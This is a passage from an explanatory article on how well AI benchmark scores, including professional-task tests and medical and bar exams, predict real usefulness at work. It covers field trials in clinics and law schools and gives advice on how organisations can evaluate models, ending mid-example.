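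This is a good argument that large increases in coding scores reflect something useful. It is weaker evidence of how useful any particular increase is, because the tools around the models and developers' skill in using them improved over the same period. He and colleagues tried to separate these influences by looking for jumps in output after three model releases. They found jumps, but they also found one just as large after an invented release date in August 2025, so they could not attribute any gain to a particular model.

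The argument is also little help in choosing between models of the same generation, which can matter a great deal. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five agents in real projects and found that, on several measures of quality and later upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from human developers. GPT-5's results with the maintainers suggest that SWE-bench scores don't always reflect such differences.

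## Do tests built from professional tasks predict results at work?

Some newer benchmarks use professional tasks, such as producing audit memos, patient summaries and product designs. These tasks resemble a job much more than exam questions do, but there is still little evidence on how well the scores predict results at work. The scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. On one test, experts judged a model's work at least as good as a professional's nearly half the time, while on another the best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

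### Four tests made from real work

An exam question usually includes the facts needed to answer it and has one right answer. A task at work produces something, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, that can be good in some ways and poor in others. The task may also require finding the relevant files or noticing that the request is based on a mistake.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The model gets a detailed brief and any accompanying files. An expert from the same occupation then compares its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks used for the main results, where graders rated its work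 as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

That is close to parity but still below it. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 55% of the time. The scores date from October 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields including 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the finished human work, which took 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, according to The Decoder's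 *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Artificial Analysis released AA-Briefcase in June 2026. Its 91 tasks belong to projects that would take weeks, and the model must work from thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model reached 50%.

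*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks that would take a professional an estimated 14 to 17 hours each, on average. Thirty model configurations made five attempts at each task. Another model checked each result against a list of criteria, typically about 50, and an attempt passed only if it met them all. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median configuration passed 0.6% and 2.5%.

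| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Detailed brief, usually with at most one file | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancer's brief and input files | A reasonable client would accept the work | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of source files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |
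| DAYJOB | Short request and 20 or more files on average | The work meets every criterion | 24.7% and 23.9% (September 2026) |

### Why the scores differ

Differences between the models tested can't explain the pattern, since GDPval has the highest score and the oldest models. The scores differ partly because some tests leave more for the model to find out for itself. GDPval briefs average 337 words and often explain where to find the data and how to approach the problem. DAYJOB requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and some of the files that come with them are irrelevant or out of date.

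In one DAYJOB task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The colleague gives no hint that one share price in the files is wrong. The price is in South African cents, but someone has entered it as rand, which are worth a hundred times as much, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting their briefs to 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to infer the missing guidance. DAYJOB may exaggerate this difficulty, since its instructions forbid the model from asking for clarification, whereas an employee could usually ask the colleague.

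The standard of success also matters, because under GDPval's rule flawed work can win if the human version is worse, and perfectly usable work can lose. When more experts reviewed the work with which GPT-5 had lost, they rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time and better than the human version 23% of the time. Most of the other ratings were "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its work was bad or catastrophic.

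Fixed criteria are stricter, but a professional might not meet all of them either. Finley and colleagues don't report how often professionals would pass, so we can't tell from the model's score of 24.7% how far it is from human performance. The human pass rate could be well below 100%, as it was in METR's study of code changes, where maintainers accepted only 68% of the human work. A design can also satisfy every item on a list and still fall short of professional standards, which is why Mazeika and colleagues decided against fixed criteria.

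Finally, the tests differ in the kind and length of work they contain. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and audio production, and its projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Even within GDPval, models did best on the shortest tasks.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose that a task has 50 criteria, and that a model meets each with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

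0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A model that meets each criterion 97% of the time would therefore pass only about 22% of its attempts. To pass 90%, it would have to meet each criterion 99.8% of the time.

Since 22% is close to the leading score on DAYJOB, one might conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always comes close to passing. Its results under more lenient rules show otherwise:

| Attempts accepted | Invented model (0.97 per criterion) | Claude Opus 5.5, healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, finance |
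|---|---|---|---|
| Those that meet every criterion | 22% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Those that miss at most one | 56% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Those that meet at least 90% | 99.6% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

About four in ten attempts met less than 90% of the criteria. If errors were independent, almost every attempt would have met at least 90%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain attempts that missed large parts of the task. All-or-nothing scoring lowers the result a great deal, but many of the failed attempts were not close to passing.

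Partial credit can hide a decisive error. On the fund reports, GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors with a net effect of $132,000 and advised holding the reports back. It then wrote that nothing else prevented their release, which left the $25.7 million error in place. That task has 20 equally weighted criteria, so an attempt that gave the wrong advice about releasing the reports but met the other 19 criteria would still pass at a threshold of 95%.

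All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite weakness, because a draft fails for a missing detail just as it does for a disastrous mistake. If a reviewer can add the detail in five minutes, the draft may be almost as useful as a perfect one. The lenient scores are therefore more relevant than the strict one when an expert will correct the draft, and less relevant when nobody will check it.

Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an attempt met, flawless work on a task with 50 criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. The grader for DAYJOB is Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer as the leading model. Finley and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with human experts.

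The models' ranking depends much less on the threshold. Kendall's τ between the strict ranking and the ranking at the 95% threshold was 0.85 in healthcare and 0.92 in finance.

### From a win rate to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time the models could save. In one scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task unaided if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

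*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the model's win rate against professionals, and *H* the time to do the task unaided. For GPT-5, the averages were about 4.5 minutes for *M*, 109 minutes for *R*, 39% for *w* and 404 minutes for *H*. The expected time is about 360 minutes, 11% less than working alone.

GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and using it would have made the professional about 15% slower. A model needs a win rate above about 28% to save time, because reviewing its work takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task. As with the insurer's letters, a better model can still slow the work down if checking its output takes more time than it saves.

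These are calculations from averages, and nobody measured professionals doing the tasks with GPT-5. The estimate is too pessimistic because it treats all work judged worse than a human's as useless, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic.

### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper substitute for GDPval. They had language models write typical requests for 43 of its 44 occupations, tested ten models on them, and had another model grade the answers. The rank correlation between these scores and GDPval scores for the same occupation averaged 0.67. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two tests with that correlation rank about three in four pairs of models in the same order. In most comparisons,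 the generated tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, although not all of these results were statistically significant.

The researchers' requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, and they estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000. The correlation with GDPval is useful to anyone who can't afford expert-written tasks, but it isn't evidence about results at work, because GDPval is itself a benchmark.

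Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. The general factor makes the expected link between progress and usefulness plausible but does not confirm it.

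Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually and on many kinds of task at once. When scores rise on one professional test, AI has therefore probably improved on untested tasks too. But the evaluations don't measure what the workers achieve with a model in their own jobs.

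### Do better models help professionals more?

The economist Ali Merali tested this more directly in two randomised experiments, in which professionals did the same kinds of task with one of 13 language models or with none.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale, and high grades earned a bonus. Access to any model cut the average time from 601 to 414 seconds.

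For every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points. The paper also calculates the speed gain using the logarithm of the time, which gives about 9%. The reduction in time was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on an initial task without AI, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones.

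Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks, so this suggests that models with better scores also gave more useful help. But each text took only about ten minutes, and translation suits language models unusually well.

A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), extended the test to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report, analysing an experiment or preparing slides, took about 26 minutes on average. Merali reports that each year of progress in models reduced this time by 8%.

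That figure may partly reflect the difference between having AI and not having it, because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022. Among people who had AI, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 16% less time to 6% more, so the better models may not have made people any faster.

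The overall benefit of having AI is also smaller than the headline number. Merali reports that earnings per minute rose by 81%, but the plain averages in the appendix are $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, a gain of 50%. Average time fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance. Earnings per minute can rise by much more than average time falls because a few people who finish very quickly raise the average a lot.

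The results on quality are more striking. For the analysis and writing tasks, experts also graded what the models produced alone. These are the approximate grades out of 7:

| | With the weaker models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Person using the model | 4.3 | 4.3 |

People without AI averaged 3.5. Every group with AI did better, but a stronger model brought no further gain in the quality of the finished work, although a forecast based on the models' own grades would have shown a large one.

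Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' work worse by editing it. But the models may never have given them such good work, for example because people asked for help with only part of the task. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It is also weak evidence about today's agents, because participants used a text-based chat window with few tools. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, the gain in earnings, including bonuses, was only $0.34 per minute, compared with $1.58 for analysis and writing.

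Quality rose with compute in the experiment on translation but not in the one on other professions. Neither experiment ranked the models by their scores on a test like GDPval. To measure how well such a test predicts results at work, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to models with known scores and check whether those with higher-scoring models produced better work or finished sooner.

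### How much work do the tests cover?

Even a test that predicts results at work well does so only for work that resembles its tasks. According to Wan and colleagues' figures, GDPval covers 44 of the 1,016 occupations in a US government database, or about 4%.

Other estimates are higher because they count broader units. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises a study in which GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities and all the agent benchmarks together covered 56.5%. According to the same research project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, these benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. The choice of unit can greatly change the estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GDPval's 220 public tasks involve 63% of the general work activities in the same database, but only 14% of the specific tasks.

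GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both exclude some work by design. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require interaction with a person. Many jobs consist largely of such work, and a high score on either test is weak evidence that a model can do it.

### Who makes the tests

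Several of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the results. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, connects human experts with AI developers and has raised money at a valuation of $10 billion. Surge AI sells expert-made data to AI developers, and so does Scale AI, which helped create the Remote Labor Index. Low scores suggest that models need more of this data. OpenAI has a different interest because its test, GDPval, compares OpenAI's models with those of competitors, although a competitor's model came first.

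These interests don't show that the results are wrong, and outsiders can check some of them. Surge AI has published all the healthcare tasks, 50 of the 80 finance tasks and the software that runs them. But publishing the tasks risks contamination. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private, so outsiders must rely on its makers' account of how the models did.

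## Does passing a medical or legal exam show that a model is useful in practice?

Passing a licensing exam shows that a model can correctly answer many questions about medicine or law, but not that people will make better decisions with its help. In an Oxford experiment, models working alone named a relevant illness 95% of the time, but members of the public who used them did so in only about a third of cases. Health workers and law students have done better with models in several trials, although the clearest gains were in speed and in the quality of what they wrote.

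### What an exam takes for granted

For a person, a licensing exam is only one of several requirements. Clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, study for three years and then spend a year in a supervised internship (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). During that year they have to question patients, examine them and ask a senior colleague when something doesn't fit. An exam can concentrate on knowledge because the training covers these practical skills.

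Exam questions also supply facts that someone has already judged relevant. A typical medical question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results and asks for the diagnosis. Doctors who pass have usually also learned to collect such facts themselves, which is partly why the score is a reasonable guide to their competence. A model can get the same score without having questioned a patient, so researchers need separate evidence that its score reflects competence.

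Leading models now score so high that their scores don't even show which model is best. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a study of Japan's medical licensing exam, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions. All four scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and chance could explain the differences between them.

### Altered medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of medical licensing questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions:

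| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. But the altered test was harder, because a model had to rule out all the other options, whereas in the original it could pick the best one without being sure. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how many points they would have lost. The drop is still relevant to practice, since a patient's illness may not be among the first few that come to mind.

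Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions that combine a short case description with medical images. When the researchers, who work at Microsoft, removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on a benchmark called NEJM but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on another called JAMA. Many of the questions evidently don't require the image. The researchers therefore picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that it was necessary, and altered the options as well. These are GPT-5's scores:

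| Version of the questions | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5 scored nearly twice that without an image it supposedly needed. In the last row, where the wrong options came from unrelated questions, its advantage over guessing disappeared, although the right answer was still on the list. This suggests that it was using the original wrong options, which can narrow down the subject or help the model recognize a question it has seen in training.

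Gu and colleagues conclude that high scores hide brittleness and shortcuts. The scores without images support this, but the scores with images are more favourable to GPT-5. Including the image raised its score by 29 points on the original questions and by 71 on those with unrelated options. When the options were reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer answers right without the image and eight more with it, but chance could explain changes of that size.

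In another test, the researchers swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became right. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, which were now wrong, so GPT-5 must have responded to the new image in about half the cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

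GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without the images, because it often refused to answer. A doctor would want an assistant that can't see the scan to refuse, but the benchmark counts a refusal as an error.

Newer models show some of the same unreliability. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on patients' stories after altering how they were told. When the altered stories contained a contradiction, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in five of 40 cases where the other three models stayed correct. All four were equally good at recognising which problems were urgent, and the alterations seldom changed that.

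### The Oxford experiment: models, people, and people with models

Altered questions still include the facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when an ordinary person has to supply them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

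The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to groups that could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

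| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate somewhat below 50%.

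As the table shows, the models named a relevant condition on average 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario but 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so people often had a relevant condition on their screen and didn't report it.

Both losses have plausible causes in the transcripts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models' advice was also hard to use. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants reported, 39% were relevant, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. When two participants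 described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these failures. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Patients simulated by a language model were also a poor substitute for people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and had trouble with different scenarios than people did.

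These comparisons show that exam questions don't predict which scenarios people will get wrong. The experiment tested only three models, so it can't show whether people would do better with a model that has a higher exam score. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or panic. The answers date from autumn 2024, and a newer model might be better at asking for missing symptoms. Developers could improve this skill, but a licensing exam wouldn't measure the improvement.

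The models were very good at naming conditions without answer options, as long as they had the facts, so the exam format is not the only problem. They were much worse at deciding how urgent a case was, even with all the facts.

### Do doctors do better with a model?

Physicians scored about the same on written cases with GPT-4 as without it in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), even though doctors know which facts matter and so should get more out of a model than the public does. All 50 physicians had their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

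The trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit from a model that outperformed them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. In either case, a hospital that used the 92% score to predict how much the model would help its physicians would have expected far too much.

Other trials found gains. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, also found a benefit in a randomised trial. No real patient depended on the answers in these experiments.

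### Real patients in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model in daily practice. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o and checks the clinical officer's electronic notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. A green mark means the model found no problem, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red is a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

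Korom and colleagues studied the tool's introduction in early 2025. They randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to it, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without it.

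OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the notes. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so grading by model alone would have shown a larger benefit.

Much of the work went into things that exam scores don't measure. Penda put a summary of Kenyan clinical guidelines into the model's instructions and had to stop the tool from recommending tests that its clinics don't have. A medical exam from another country can't show whether a model's advice will stay within such local limits. Penda also preferred a fast model to one that reasons at length, because advice is awkward to act on if it arrives after the officer has explained the treatment.

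In the first month, officers often left the red warnings unresolved. Penda then had colleagues coach them and told each officer how they compared with the others, and the tool's effect grew afterward. GPT-4o's exam scores were the same throughout, so they couldn't have predicted the change.

### Better notes or healthier patients?

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult said in a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) tested the same tool's effect on patients in a separate randomised trial, again with GPT-4o. Their main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

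| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without the tool. But the two groups' patients were spread differently across the 16 clinics, and once the researchers accounted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

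The notes did improve. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and judged that officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of making an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same advantage in writing an appropriate treatment plan. The tool also lowered spending on antibiotics by $0.15 per patient, more than the model's cost of $0.04 per patient, although the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

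One possible explanation is that most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so better decisions rarely change what happens in two weeks. The benefit might then come from serious cases that were too rare for the trial to measure. In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer says that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not alerted her, and a specialist then confirmed a condition that may need surgery. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital stays and deaths, so rare harms could have gone unnoticed too.

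Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, whose training is much shorter than a doctor's, saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. To protect patients, a physician then examined and treated each one independently of both plans. Afterwards, the physician rated the two plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors, based at a university, rated some of the plans from the written records alone.

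The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. The university doctors, who had only the records, preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own decisions. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

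Neither a reader nor the model can tell from the notes what the health worker failed to ask. The model can therefore make a plan fit the recorded symptoms while the symptom that matters is missing, as in the Oxford conversations. Missing facts were only part of the problem, because when the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

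This casts doubt on how much the improvement in Penda's notes benefited its patients. It doesn't rule out a benefit, because Penda's officers have different training, its tool intervenes during the visit, and the Nigerian study assessed plans that nobody carried out.

### Do professionals catch the model's mistakes?

Professional supervision only makes a model safe to use if the professional can tell good advice from bad. In the Nigerian study, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and following one was about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The researchers had told them to treat the advice as potentially flawed.

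Penda's officers more often made the opposite mistake of not making full use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the 2026 trial and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice rated neutral or worse. At least 634 therefore involved good advice, and most of those were failures to use it fully.

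A more accurate model would give the Nigerian health workers fewer bad suggestions to filter out, but it would be less help to officers who don't act on warnings that are already correct.

### The bar exam dispute

The best-known exam result for a language model is GPT-4's on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. According to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito found that GPT-4 scored 297, above Arizona's demanding pass mark of 273. OpenAI said in March 2023 that this score placed it around the top 10% of test-takers.

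Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepts that GPT-4's score would be near the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. But many of them had failed in July, and repeat test-takers score much lower than test-takers in general. Among first-time test-takers, he estimates that GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

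Martínez seems right that a group full of people who failed the last exam is a poor comparison group, but this dispute doesn't affect the claim that GPT-4 would have passed. The essays deserve more attention than the headline figure, because GPT-4 did worse on them than on the exam as a whole, and a client's problem is much more like an essay question than a multiple-choice one. But even an essay question includes all the facts, some of which a client may not think to mention.

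### Legal work with and without AI

Trials of legal work give better evidence of usefulness than any exam percentile. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students realistic legal tasks, with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, which is supposed to measure the quality of legal analysis, yet its main benefit was saving time, which the exam doesn't measure.

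Newer tools also improved quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, compared law students' work without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and with Vincent AI. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that looks up sources and supplies them to a language model, which was GPT-4o according to the trial's registration (Barry, 2024, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*). The 127 students each completed six assignments. Productivity rose on five of the six, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Both tools substantially improved the quality of the work on four assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

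These gains are large, but the participants were second- and third-year students, not practising lawyers. An experienced lawyer may gain less on a routine letter, or may spot problems in a draft more quickly. The trial also set the assignments in advance, so it didn't test whether a lawyer using one of these tools would get the right facts from a client.

AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material, such as nonexistent court cases, as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced more invented material. The comparison includes students who worked without AI, so it must refer to the work students handed in, which means some of them failed to catch what o1-preview had invented. Vincent AI probably did better because it has access to legal sources, which a bar exam score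 for the underlying model wouldn't reflect.

An average exam score is also a poor guide to rare but serious errors. Suppose a model invents one citation in 100 and a brief contains 30 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is invented is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. A model that is right 99% of the time would get an excellent mark in any exam, but a lawyer who used it would still have to look up all 30 citations. At three minutes each, checking them would take an hour and a half, which reduces the time the model saves.

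## How can an organisation tell whether a model fits its own task?

The most dependable way is to test a few leading models on the organisation's own recent cases, then measure what its staff achieve with and without the best one. Public benchmark scores help decide which models to test. A modest trial can detect a useful time saving, but measuring the rare errors that could cancel it out may take thousands of cases.

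### Narrowing the field

Testing a model properly takes days of skilled work, so an organisation first has to narrow the choice to two or three candidates. Public benchmarks are good enough to rule out models that score clearly lower on several tests resembling the work. Models with similar scores can rank differently on real work, as GPT-5 did when maintainers reviewed its code, so the organisation should keep every model near the top.

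Vendors often quote benchmark scores, and the review by Bean and colleagues gives buyers reason to question them. The researchers searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. These articles often lacked validity evidence and statistical tests. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The experts' own judgements were not very consistent, with agreement averaging 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, when a second expert read 46 of the articles. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

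Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. Each can become a question for a vendor:

| Advice to benchmark makers | Question for a vendor |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Which parts of our task does this test leave out? |
| Measure nothing else | Can a model lose points just for the format of its answer? |
| Choose representative items | Where did the items come from, and how closely do they resemble our cases? |
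| Admit the limits of reused data | Did any items come from an older benchmark or a published exam? |
| Prepare for contamination | How did the model do on items that its developer could not have seen? |
| Use statistics | Is your lead over the next model larger than the margin of error? |
| Analyse the errors | What does the model get wrong, and how serious are its worst errors? |
| Justify the test's validity | What evidence links a higher score to better results in work like ours? |

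A buyer should also ask which harness produced the score and whether the product uses the same one. Many vendors won't have a good answer to the last question in the table, because few studies have looked for the evidence needed to answer it. Their model may still be excellent, but the buyer will have to gather that evidence itself.

### Which errors matter?

Before testing a model, the organisation should write down the task, who will use the output, and which errors it can't accept. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts the purpose first in its guidance, and gives the example of a tool that screens job applications. One employer may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates, and another to filter out unqualified ones, so a tool that suits the first employer could fail the second. A standard written down early is also harder to relax later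 for a model that everyone likes.

The time it takes to correct errors can determine which model is better. In this invented example, a pension administrator wants a model to draft replies to members' questions. A clerk checks each draft but misses some errors, such as a wrong deadline, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to correct.

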